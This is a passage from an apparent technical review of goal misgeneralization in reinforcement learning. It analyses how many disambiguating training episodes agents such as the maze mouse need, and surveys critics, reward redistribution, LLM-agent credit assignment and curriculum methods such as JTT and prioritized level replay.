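A single correctly labeled example is enough to give the right direction. A delay of 100 steps raises N because discounting shrinks the reward to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its value, and N is inversely proportional to the square of that factor. The maze experiments used a discount of 0.999, at which the same delay would raise N only from 36 to 44. But a longer delay also leaves time for other events to affect the return, which increases σ.

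### Why the share can matter more than proportionally

If 36 disambiguating episodes are enough and they make up 2% of training, the agent should need 1,800 episodes in total. This assumes that the other 98% don't affect the decision at the fork. But in a network, those episodes change many of the same weights, and their returns also vary for unrelated reasons.

Suppose ambiguous episodes add as much noise to these weights as disambiguating ones, but no signal. After M episodes in total, the expected gradient is αMq(1 − q)Δ, while the random error is σ√(Mq(1 − q)). The number of episodes needed is then

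M = N / α²

For α = 2% and q = 0.5, this is 90,000 episodes instead of 1,800, and the number of disambiguating episodes among them rises from 36 to 1,800. Halving the share of disambiguating episodes quadruples the total required, so the number of disambiguating episodes required doubles.

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. If ρ is the noise variance of an ambiguous episode divided by that of a disambiguating one, then

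M = N(α + (1 − α)ρ) / α²

| Noise from ambiguous episodes (ρ) | Total at α = 10% | Total at α = 2% | Total at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 0.01 | 390 | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| 0.1 | 680 | 10,600 | 39,000 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 90,000 | 360,000 |

In supervised learning, ρ becomes small as the model fits the majority, because the logistic loss has a very small gradient on images the classifier already gets right. If the gradient has magnitude 0.01 for a majority image and 0.99 for a minority image, the majority image contributes about 1/10,000 as much variance as the minority image.

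Mastering the ambiguous levels doesn't always reduce the noise in RL. In a game with random outcomes, even a perfect player's returns vary, and the algorithm keeps reinforcing actions that happened to precede good luck. The noise shrinks if the policy becomes nearly deterministic. But if the policy becomes nearly deterministic on the disambiguating levels too, q approaches 0 or 1 there, and the signal also shrinks.

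The mazes may be closer to the proportional case, since nothing random happens to the mouse once the maze is generated, and an agent that can see the whole maze can predict its return well. No one has measured ρ for these mazes. CoinRun and language-model tasks may differ.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events such as a failed network link or a gust of wind that tips over a robot. These events are rare, strongly affect the return, and happen regardless of what the agent does. The draw of a disambiguating level is also independent of the agent's actions. At their natural frequency, such events make estimates of a policy's value converge slowly and vary widely.

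One solution is to make rare events more frequent in a simulator and correct for this with importance weights, which multiply each outcome by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. The algorithm starts by simulating the rare event half the time, then adjusts that rate according to how much the event contributes to the value. It did well compared with ordinary learning on randomly generated problems and a large network-planning task, but it only estimates the value of a fixed policy and doesn't improve the policy.

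In the model above, such a correction helps only if ambiguous episodes add fairly little noise. Suppose a designer raises the share of disambiguating episodes from 2% to 50%, then weights them by 0.04 and ambiguous episodes by 1.96 to preserve the original average. If ambiguous episodes add no noise, the total number of episodes needed falls from 1,800 to 72. If they are as noisy as the others, it rises from 90,000 to about 173,000, because the large weight also magnifies their noise. Without the weights, 144 episodes would be enough in the noisy case, but the algorithm would maximize the average return over a different mixture of levels.

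### Batches with no disambiguating level

An RL algorithm updates the policy after each batch, and when α is small, some batches contain no evidence about the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 256 levels per batch, so the chance that a batch contains no disambiguating level is (1 − α)²⁵⁶.

| α | Batches with no disambiguating level | Batches in which the agent never follows the true goal in one, if q = 0.01 |
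|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost none | 77% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 8% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 77% | 99.7% |

The distribution of disambiguating levels among batches can matter because PPO limits how far one batch can raise an action's probability, in these experiments to about 10%. Three successes in similar situations may therefore raise the probability little more than one success would if they all fall in the same batch, but in three separate batches each could raise it again. If every update simply added up gradients, the distribution would make little difference.

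At that pace, q needs about 41 successful rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5. With α = 1%, only about one batch in 40 contains a success at first, though successes become more common as q rises. If each successful batch raised q by the full 10% and nothing lowered it again, q would reach 0.5 in roughly 440 rounds. Training in the two cheese games lasted about 6,100 rounds, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the corner mouse misgeneralized at 1%. A single success may move the policy much less than the limit allows, and the ambiguous batches that follow may undo the change.

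### How critics reduce the noise

PPO usually trains two networks, or two parts of one network. The actor is the policy, and the critic supplies the learned baseline, a prediction V(s) of the return from situation s. If the critic predicts 90% of the variance in returns, N falls from 36 to about 4, and the number of episodes in the noisiest case falls from 90,000 to 9,000.

The critic can also replace part of the return. After each step, the algorithm computes how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted:

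δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation then combines these differences into an advantage for the action at time t:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel out, leaving the full return minus V(sₜ). With a smaller λ, distant events count for less and the algorithm relies more on the critic's predictions soon after the action. This reduces noise but introduces bias if the predictions are wrong.

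Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. both used γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so the direct weight of a reward halves with about every 13 steps of delay. A reward 100 steps after the crucial turn has a direct weight of only 0.5%. For the turn to get more credit than that, the critic's prediction has to rise when the mouse heads toward the cheese. A discount of 0.999 can therefore make the algorithm seem better at handling delay than it is.

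### A critic with its own proxy

A critic learns to predict returns by regression, so it can rely on spurious features just as a classifier can. If the coin is always beside the end wall, the coin and the wall predict the reward equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned in CoinRun by comparing its predictions on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

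They also mapped which parts of the image most affected the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the maps don't rule out some role for the coin.

They then compared the critic with the actor by making the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so if the actor had pursued what the critic valued most, the agent would have stayed there or come back. Instead, in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right, even though both used the same convolutional network to process the image.

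The result shows that an actor's goal can't be inferred from its critic. But these agents had trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so they had no disambiguating levels to learn from, and the result doesn't show that the critic's proxy caused the actor's.

A critic could interfere when such levels are present. Suppose, for example, that there is no discounting over time (γ = 1), λ is still 0.95, and the critic predicts a return of 0.5 at the fork, 0.7 all along the route to an empty corner, and 0.3 all along the route to the cheese. The cheese is 15 steps away, and a mouse that goes to the corner stays there until the episode ends at step 128.

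- For the turn toward the cheese, A = (0.3 − 0.5) + 0.95¹⁵ × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.12.
- For the turn toward the corner, A = (0.7 − 0.5) − 0.95¹²⁸ × 0.7 ≈ 0.20.

The turn toward the corner gets the higher advantage, although it led to no reward and the turn toward the cheese led to the full reward. The expected update therefore makes the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. More episodes would not help while the critic's predictions stayed the same, because averaging removes noise but not bias. With λ = 1, the advantages would be 0.5 for the turn toward the cheese and −0.5 for the turn toward the corner.

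The critic's predictions would change, however, because it learns from failures as well as successes. Whenever the mouse waits in an empty corner, the critic's target is zero, which is evidence that the corner has no value by itself. When q is small, the critic gets this evidence in nearly every solvable disambiguating maze, whereas the actor gets a reward for the true goal in only a fraction q of them. The supervised lessons about minority fractions may therefore apply more directly to the critic than to the actor, although the critic still needs some successes to learn the value of the cheese.

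### When the proxy is also a means

In the corner maze, the mouse could ignore the corner completely and still do well. But in Keys and Chests, it needs keys to open chests, which is what it's rewarded for, so collecting keys is an instrumental goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of the keys. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen, leaving chests unopened. Agents encounter keys more often than they receive the reward, which fits the researchers' view that denser proxies are easier to learn.

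The return at stake can be very small. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, suppose a mouse that already has three keys makes a five-step detour for a fourth. It then opens all three chests five steps later, which lowers its return by about 0.015 at a discount of 0.999. With σ = 1 and q = 0.5, detecting a difference this small takes about 160,000 such decisions, compared with 36 when the whole reward is at stake. A good critic could greatly reduce that number, and a maze can contain several unnecessary detours. The mouse also loses more return if the delays use up the 128-step limit before it opens the last chest.

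Meanwhile, collecting keys is useful in the ambiguous levels. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, missing a key means opening one fewer chest, a loss of nearly 1. If a single parameter controlled how strongly the mouse pursued keys in every situation, a loss of 0.015 in disambiguating levels would outweigh a gain of 1 in ambiguous ones only if α exceeded 98.5%. The agent has to learn a conditional rule instead, such as collecting keys only while it holds fewer keys than there are unopened chests. More disambiguating levels help only if the network can distinguish the two situations.

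A critic may strengthen the habit of collecting keys. Once it has learned that keys lead to chests, its prediction rises whenever the mouse picks one up, so the pickup gets credit before any chest opens. This is useful when keys are scarce, but if the prediction also rises for a surplus key, the mouse gets credit for collecting something worthless. The Keys and Chests experiments don't test this explanation directly, since Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun.

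### Moving delayed rewards closer to their causes

An algorithm can move a delayed reward closer to the action that earned it, instead of waiting for a critic to learn from the delayed reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) showed why delayed rewards make learning difficult. For methods that learn from the critic's own later predictions, the number of updates needed to correct their bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Methods that use complete returns avoid this bias but have high variance, because they average over everything that could happen before the reward arrives.

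RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's total return from its sequence of situations and actions. Each step then gets a reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step. If the prediction jumps when the mouse turns left at step 12, that turn gets most of the credit. In the ideal case, the expected new reward is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where Q is the expected return after taking an action in a given situation. No further reward is then expected after any step, so an algorithm can judge each action by its immediate reward.

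RUDDER was exponentially faster than several standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. Adding it to PPO also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards.

The return predictor is another supervised model that can learn a proxy. If most successful episodes end in the corner, the predicted return may jump when the mouse turns toward the corner, even if the cheese is elsewhere. The redistributed rewards must still add up to the episode's actual return, so a reward of +1 for the turn would have to be offset later, perhaps by −1 when the mouse finds the corner empty. An algorithm that counts both rewards can still learn that the trip was worthless, but one that uses only the immediate reward would reinforce the wrong turn.

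Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing reward within an episode, even poorly, leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as each episode's total stays the same. This does not prevent goal misgeneralization when α is small, because a proxy-seeking policy can already be nearly optimal. To help, the redistribution would have to make credit clearer in the rare disambiguating episodes, but its predictor has to learn from those same episodes.

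Later methods redistribute the return differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share of the return, and another that fits the return using random subsets of steps. Equal shares are simple and can't favor a particular proxy, but they don't identify the fork.

### Long runs by language-model agents

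Language models are increasingly trained on tasks with hundreds of thousands of tokens and a single reward at the end. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a setup in which an agent reasons, acts and receives an observation over many turns, then gives a final answer that earns a reward of 0 or 1. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

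GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. As Zhang points out, a single wrong tool call in the third turn then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a related problem with the baseline. The baseline is the average reward from the start of the task, and it doesn't change as the run goes well or badly. An excellent decision therefore gets a negative advantage if an earlier mistake has already ruined the run.

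Suppose one turn out of 64 separates the true goal from the proxy, and choosing the true goal raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, so Δ is 0.1. The other turns cause most of the variation in the reward, so σ is about 0.5. With k = 3, the formula gives about 900 disambiguating runs at q = 0.5 and about 4,700 at q = 0.05. Each run may involve more than 100,000 tokens, so these runs take far more compute than the same number of mazes.

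A critic could reduce the noise, but training one at this scale takes a lot of compute. Several recent methods therefore try to assign credit to individual steps without a critic. *GraphHCA* (2026) compares the estimated probability of success before and after each action. If an action raises it from 20% to 60%, the ratio is 3, and the method treats the action as important. For a choice between goals, this works only if the estimates are based on enough disambiguating runs. Otherwise, a step toward the proxy may also appear to raise the chance of success.

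*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with noisier credit for each step. It sets the mixture according to how improbable each of the model's responses was compared with the others in the same run. This might help when q is low, since following the true goal would then be an unusual choice. But a response can also be improbable because of its wording, and the method averages improbability over all of the response's tokens. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. These success rates don't measure which goal an agent would pursue if two goals required different actions.

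Recorded runs may lack the information needed to assign credit. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action and every run earns a reward of 1. The records are equally consistent with one action being half a point better on average than the other and with it being half a point worse. More records of the same kind can't determine which is true, because none of them include what the other action would have earned in the same hidden situation.

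The remedy is to restore the same state, try both actions, and continue under the same conditions each time. Researchers could do this at the fork in a disambiguating task by running half the copies toward the true goal and half toward the proxy. The comparison would be as efficient as one with q = 0.5 even if the agent almost never chose the true goal, and events before the fork would add no noise. But restoring the text of a conversation isn't enough if the agent has also changed files or a website. The researchers also need to know where the two goals start to require different actions, which is hard if they haven't identified the proxy.

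## When disambiguating episodes arrive and how long training lasts

The thresholds of roughly 10% and 1% that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in the two cheese games apply to agents trained for 200 million steps. An agent trained ten times as long with the same share of disambiguating levels meets ten times as many of them, so a smaller share might be enough. Timing could matter too, because an agent that has already learned to go to the corner rarely tries going to cheese placed elsewhere, so it may learn less from a disambiguating level than it would have at the start of training.

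### A mouse that improves in steps

Elliott and colleagues followed a mouse through training in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, an 11-by-11 grid with walls only around the edge. They placed the cheese on a random square with probability α and in the top left corner otherwise. Nearly all random placements are disambiguating, so α means almost the same as before, but they used much larger values, from 0.4 to 0.7. At α = 0.6, the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of levels. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly instead of estimating it from a sample.

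They used REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, without a baseline. Each update averaged over 9,600 levels, which kept the noise down. The mouse's regret stayed nearly constant for long periods and then fell quickly. At intermediate values of α, its behavior typically went through three stages:

1. It moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It takes a shortest route to the corner, going by way of the cheese if it can.
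3. It takes a shortest route to the cheese.

A corner-seeking mouse in stage 2 still gets the cheese whenever the cheese lies on a shortest route to the corner. Counting the possible positions shows that the mouse misses it in about 71% of random placements.

With α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, all three stages appeared in 23 of 25 runs. In the run that Elliott and colleagues present in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million levels. The cheese had been on a random square in around 60% of those levels. The mouse therefore learned the proxy first even though disambiguating levels were plentiful from the first update.

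The discount factor γ also affected the sequence. The researchers trained 14 or 15 mice for each of twelve combinations of α and γ. A higher γ delayed the move from stage 1 to stage 2, probably because a slow route lowers the return less when γ is high. Arriving 20 steps late lowers the return by 46% at γ = 0.97, but by only 18% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, the mice skipped the corner-seeking stage and went directly from stage 1 to stage 3.

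A simple formula fits the number of updates between stages 1 and 2 well:

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

The positive coefficient on α means that more random placements slightly delayed the move out of stage 1, although the researchers expected a larger α to make that move more attractive. They give no formula for the move from the corner to the cheese, which matters more for goal misgeneralization.

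### The trade-off between regret and complexity

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures a policy's complexity. If no small change improves a parameter setting, the volume of nearby settings whose regret is within ε of its regret shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. A policy with a small λ is simple in the sense that many nearby parameter settings do almost as well.

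The learner in the theory doesn't have one current policy. It spreads probability over all parameter settings and gives less to those with high estimated regret. After n episodes, a group of similar policies with regret G and complexity λ has a score, known as its free energy, of approximately

nG + λ ln n

The learner favors the group with the lowest score. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with higher regret can win at first and lose later. Suppose policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 has less regret. They swap places at the critical sample size n*, where

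n*/ln n* = (λ₂ − λ₁)/(G₁ − G₂)

The estimates of λ rose from stage to stage, as the theory predicts. Averaged over 25 trained networks, they were about 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The complexity gap between seeking the corner and seeking the cheese is therefore about 200.

A corner-seeking policy loses reward only in disambiguating levels, so the regret gap is proportional to α. Suppose, for example, that the complexity gap is 200 and the policy loses an average of 0.2 in each disambiguating level, which makes the regret gap 0.2α.

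| α | Critical sample size n* | Disambiguating episodes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117,000 | 11,700 |
| 1% | 1.4 million | 14,200 |
| 0.1% | 16.6 million | 16,600 |

When the share of disambiguating episodes falls by a factor of ten, the total number of episodes needed rises by a factor of about twelve, so the number of disambiguating episodes needed rises by only about a fifth. On this account, training requires something closer to a fixed number of disambiguating episodes than a fixed fraction, and the threshold fraction falls as training gets longer. The two-goal model implies the same, because its escape times are proportional to 1/α.

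The trade-off also applies to supervised learning, where the theory was first worked out. With a 1% minority, a classifier that uses only the background has an average loss 0.056 higher than one that uses the bird's shape. If the complexity gap were again 200, the critical sample size would be about 38,000 examples. At the same share of disambiguating levels, a mouse that lost its entire reward in each one would need about 248,000 episodes. The classifier would need fewer examples because a confident mistake raises its loss by more than a failed level lowers the mouse's reward.

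However, longer training affects n differently in the two settings. For a classifier, n is the number of distinct images, so repeated passes through Waterbirds give the network more opportunity to memorize without increasing n. An agent that trains on-policy with newly generated levels gets fresh data at every update, so longer training increases n. The warning from supervised learning that long training can lead to memorization may therefore apply less to the mazes than to CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues reused a fixed set of 100,000 levels.

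### What the critical sample size can predict

The theory describes an idealized learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent moves from one setting to a nearby one. Elliott and colleagues say the relationship between the two is still an open problem. Their experiments support the qualitative predictions that regret falls in steps and that complexity rises at each step, but do not test the formula for n*.

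Their settings allow a rough check. At γ = 0.98, a corner-seeking mouse loses about 0.62 of its return on average when the cheese is on a random square, so at α = 0.6 the regret gap is about 0.37. With the estimated complexity gap, n* is roughly 4,600 episodes, less than half of one batch. The trained mouse was still going to the corner after 19 million levels, more than 4,000 times n*.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the units. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but cut n* by slightly more than a factor of ten. The theory includes a constant that converts regret into probability, which the formula sets to 1 by convention. Batch size also matters, because gradient descent needs a certain number of updates to change a network. With 9,600 levels in each update, the number of episodes grows quickly whether or not the mouse needs them all.

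The formula is therefore a better guide to how n* changes with α than to the size of n*. Even for that use, the corner-seeking policy must be a local minimum of regret, where no small change to the network improves the return. The variance of the regret estimates must also meet a condition that researchers would have to verify for a policy like this one. If the policy is instead on a plateau with a very small gradient, the time training spends there may depend more on q than on complexity.

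The network also seems to change more at the last step than its behavior on ambiguous levels indicates. The researchers also estimated complexity using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where stages 2 and 3 both have zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope when the mouse switched from going to the corner to going to the cheese, although these estimates varied much more between runs.

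### Longer training at a fixed share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues directly tested the effect of training length in Cheese on a Dish, the game where domain randomization had worked best. They extended training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps and evaluated the agents every 100 million steps, with three random seeds per setting.

The extra training reduced goal misgeneralization only slightly overall. At α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At smaller shares, further training brought diminishing returns, and even after 1,500 million steps domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The researchers note that this fits their Theorem 1, since longer training should lower the tolerance ε, and with it the share at which the proxy is still good enough.

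The weak effect at small shares might seem to show that more training can't make up for a low α. But the number of disambiguating levels stayed small in those runs:

| α | Disambiguating levels in 200 million steps | In 1,500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,600 | 117,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 11,700 |
| 0.01% | 156 | 1,170 |
| 0.001% | 16 | 117 |

An agent trained at α = 0.01% for 1,500 million steps meets fewer disambiguating levels than one trained at 0.1% for 200 million steps, and the agent at 0.1% still misgeneralized. The agent at 0.01% would need 20 billion steps to meet 15,600 disambiguating levels, the number that was enough at α = 1%. The experiment is therefore compatible with the idea that only the number of disambiguating levels matters, since even the longest runs were too short for agents at the smallest shares to meet enough of them.

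This result is also compatible with a stricter rule. In the previous section's model, if ambiguous episodes add as much noise as disambiguating ones, the total number of episodes needed grows as 1/α² instead of 1/α. Agents at α = 0.1% improved with up to 7.5 times the training. That much training would be enough if the threshold at 200 million steps was below 0.75% under the 1/α rule, or below about 0.27% under the 1/α² rule. The tested shares are too far apart to rule out either. The threshold falls with longer training under both rules, but more slowly under the 1/α² rule.

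### Goals learned one after another

So far, α has stayed constant throughout each run. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when the training levels change partway through. They trained agents with PPO in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal throughout. Another 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more. The researchers later added 190 agents whose mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that earns no reward.

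The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colors and shapes that had never been goals. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. When they gave each object a single score, similar to a chess rating, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

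Early goals had a lasting influence. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had earned any reward in the second stage. Features shared by the two goals also blocked the learning of new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

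Brown and Young model this with a few values that change during training. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn, and an object's value is the sum of its color and shape values. Training raises both equally until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. If the target is 1 and all values start at 0, the results are as follows.

| Training order | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
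|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, and the cross shape gets half of that. Order matters only when the goals share a feature, and the trained agents likewise showed strong order effects only for such goals.

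The order of the training stages still explained only a small part of the overall variation, and mattered much less than what the agents trained on. The full model, which also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, had an average prediction error of 0.151. The error was 0.153 for a version that ignored order, 0.204 for one that considered only the last stage, and 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. An agent's most recent goal was therefore a poor predictor on its own. Including order made a larger difference when the researchers fitted the models to single-stage agents and used them to predict two-stage agents. The error was then 0.185 with order and 0.202 without it.

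The analysis of persistence and order covers only mazes without distractors, so an agent that had learned to value blue diamonds never found an unrewarded one in the second stage. The corner mouse, by contrast, always has a corner to visit and can find it empty in a disambiguating maze, which should make its old habit easier to unlearn. Each agent had only one random seed, but the researchers averaged over many pairs of goals, which partly makes up for this.

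### Primacy bias and gradient starvation

Brown and Young connect their results to two known effects. Persistent early goals resemble primacy bias, the outsized influence that early training data can have on deep RL agents (Nikishin et al., 2022). The blocking of new features resembles gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate the updates and suppress the learning of other useful features (Pezeshki et al., 2021).

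The one-weight classifier from the first section illustrates how strong gradient starvation can be. At the start of training, the upward gradient on the weight for the bird's shape is 0.5. With a 5% minority, it falls to 0.095 once the background weight has settled.

A minority image that arrives at this point still has a strong effect on a classifier, but a disambiguating episode that arrives after an RL agent has settled on the proxy has almost no effect on average, because the agent rarely tries the true goal. Late evidence should therefore be a bigger problem for RL agents than for classifiers.

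### Early, late or evenly spread

The two-goal model shows how large the difference might be. Suppose an agent starts at q = 0.5, but a first stage of ambiguous levels lowers q to 0.01 because the proxy is easier to learn. With rewards, raising q to 0.9 then takes 121/α, compared with 13.3/α if disambiguating levels were present from the start, so the agent needs about nine times as many disambiguating episodes. With labels, the corresponding times are 15.8/α and 10.2/α, so introducing disambiguating examples late requires only about 1.5 times as many of them.

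This favors early disambiguation. But an agent that can't yet navigate a maze seldom reaches the point where the goals separate, so it may learn little more from the earliest disambiguating episodes than from ambiguous ones.

Stopping the disambiguating levels early is also risky. If only ambiguous levels remain, the reward does not prevent the agent from drifting back toward the proxy. Agents in the Frozen T-Maze lost their early ability to cope with a slip in a similar way. Brown and Young observed that early goals lasted, which suggests that such a loss might be slow, but their second stages ran for only 3 million steps.

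PPO limits how far one batch can raise a choice's probability, which is another reason to spread the levels out. Overall, the indirect evidence favors introducing disambiguating levels as soon as the agent has the basic skills to use them, and continuing to include some until training ends. Adding them only at the end looks like the weakest option for an agent that learns from rewards, unless something else makes it try the true goal more often.

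None of these experiments compares the schedules at the same total number of disambiguating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues and Elliott and colleagues used disambiguating maze levels at a constant rate under domain randomization, while Brown and Young changed the goal between stages. A direct test could give every mouse 50,000 disambiguating levels and place them in the first third of training, in the last third, or evenly throughout. With 1.56 million levels per run, those levels would make up about 3.2% of training. That share lies between one at which the corner mouse misgeneralized and one near its threshold, so an effect of timing should be easier to see than at either extreme.

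## Raising the share of disambiguating episodes during training

If disambiguating levels or minority examples are too rare, developers can train on those levels more often or give those examples more weight. Both methods require finding the rare cases first, which is much easier when every example has a label.

### Finding minority examples

In the Waterbirds dataset, group reweighting, which makes all groups count equally, gives each image of a waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and each image of a landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. To set these weights, the designer has to know the spurious feature in advance and record it for every training image.

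Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) needs the same information, but it adjusts the weights during training. It minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, each group has a weight. When the algorithm draws an example, it increases the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, rescales all the weights so they add up to 1, and multiplies the example's gradient by its group's new weight. A group with a high loss therefore counts for more until its loss comes down.

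Fixed weights can't always achieve the same result. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. In their experiments with strong regularization, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, a few points above reweighting. On MultiNLI, where reweighting did worse than ordinary training, group DRO reached 77.7%.

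*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, JTT, that needs no group labels on the training set. JTT first trains an ordinary classifier for a limited number of passes and records the training images it gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on the same data, with each of those images repeated many times. This works because a classifier whose training stops early relies mostly on the spurious feature, so many of its mistakes are on minority images.

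| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The list for Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training set. Together with the group sizes, the reported figures imply that the list had about 257 images, of which roughly 118, or 46%, were minority images. Only 5% of the training set is minority images, so the first classifier's mistakes are a good way to find them. However, the list missed about half of the 240 minority images, and nearly all of those it missed were landbirds on water. If the second stage repeated each listed image 50 times, minority images would make up about 35% of its training data.

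JTT still needs some group labels to choose how long to train the first classifier and how often to repeat the listed images. Liu and colleagues made these choices using worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, though, since 119 labeled images were enough to reach 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

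They also found that updating the list too often hurt accuracy. When they recomputed it from the second classifier's mistakes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 passes, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 88.6% with updates every 50. They don't have a full explanation for this. RL methods can't simply make one list and keep it, because the agent may have nothing left to learn from a level that was useful early in training.

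### A buffer of high-regret levels

In RL, the closest equivalent of these methods is unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm adapts the training levels to the agent. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a simple form of it, prioritized level replay (PLR). PLR stores levels the agent has played and replays those from which the agent seems likely to learn most. The aim was to improve general skill, and PLR matched the best earlier test scores on Procgen, a set of games that includes CoinRun.

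Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, modified PLR to select levels by regret. Their version, robust PLR, repeatedly chooses at random between screening new levels and training on stored ones:

1. To screen, it draws new levels from the training distribution and runs the current policy in them without updating the policy. It estimates the regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer of fixed size.
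2. To train, it draws levels from the buffer, updates the policy on them, and estimates their regret again. A level that the agent has mastered loses its place to others.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the usual rule for drawing levels from the buffer. One part of a level's probability is larger for levels with higher-ranked scores. The other part grows with the time since the level was last used, so the algorithm eventually checks old scores. If the set of training levels is finite, as in CoinRun, the algorithm can also replay more as it runs out of new levels. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), the probability of replay equals the share of levels the agent has already seen.

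Robust PLR never trains the agent on a newly drawn level because training on random levels weakens a guarantee about worst-case regret. The guarantee comes from treating training as a game in which the agent is trained to maximize its return and the level-selecting algorithm, called the adversary, selects levels to maximize the agent's regret. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible. Jiang and colleagues show that when returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction 1 − p of the training levels is random, worst-case regret can exceed this minimum by up to 2(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 with these returns.

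PLR can only replay levels that the generator happens to produce. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, an algorithm that also makes new levels by editing old ones. After training on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited level if it estimates that the agent's regret there is high. In the paper's maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and built up complicated mazes. On a measure that leaves out the best and worst results, its agents solved nearly all the test mazes, while PLR scored below 80%.

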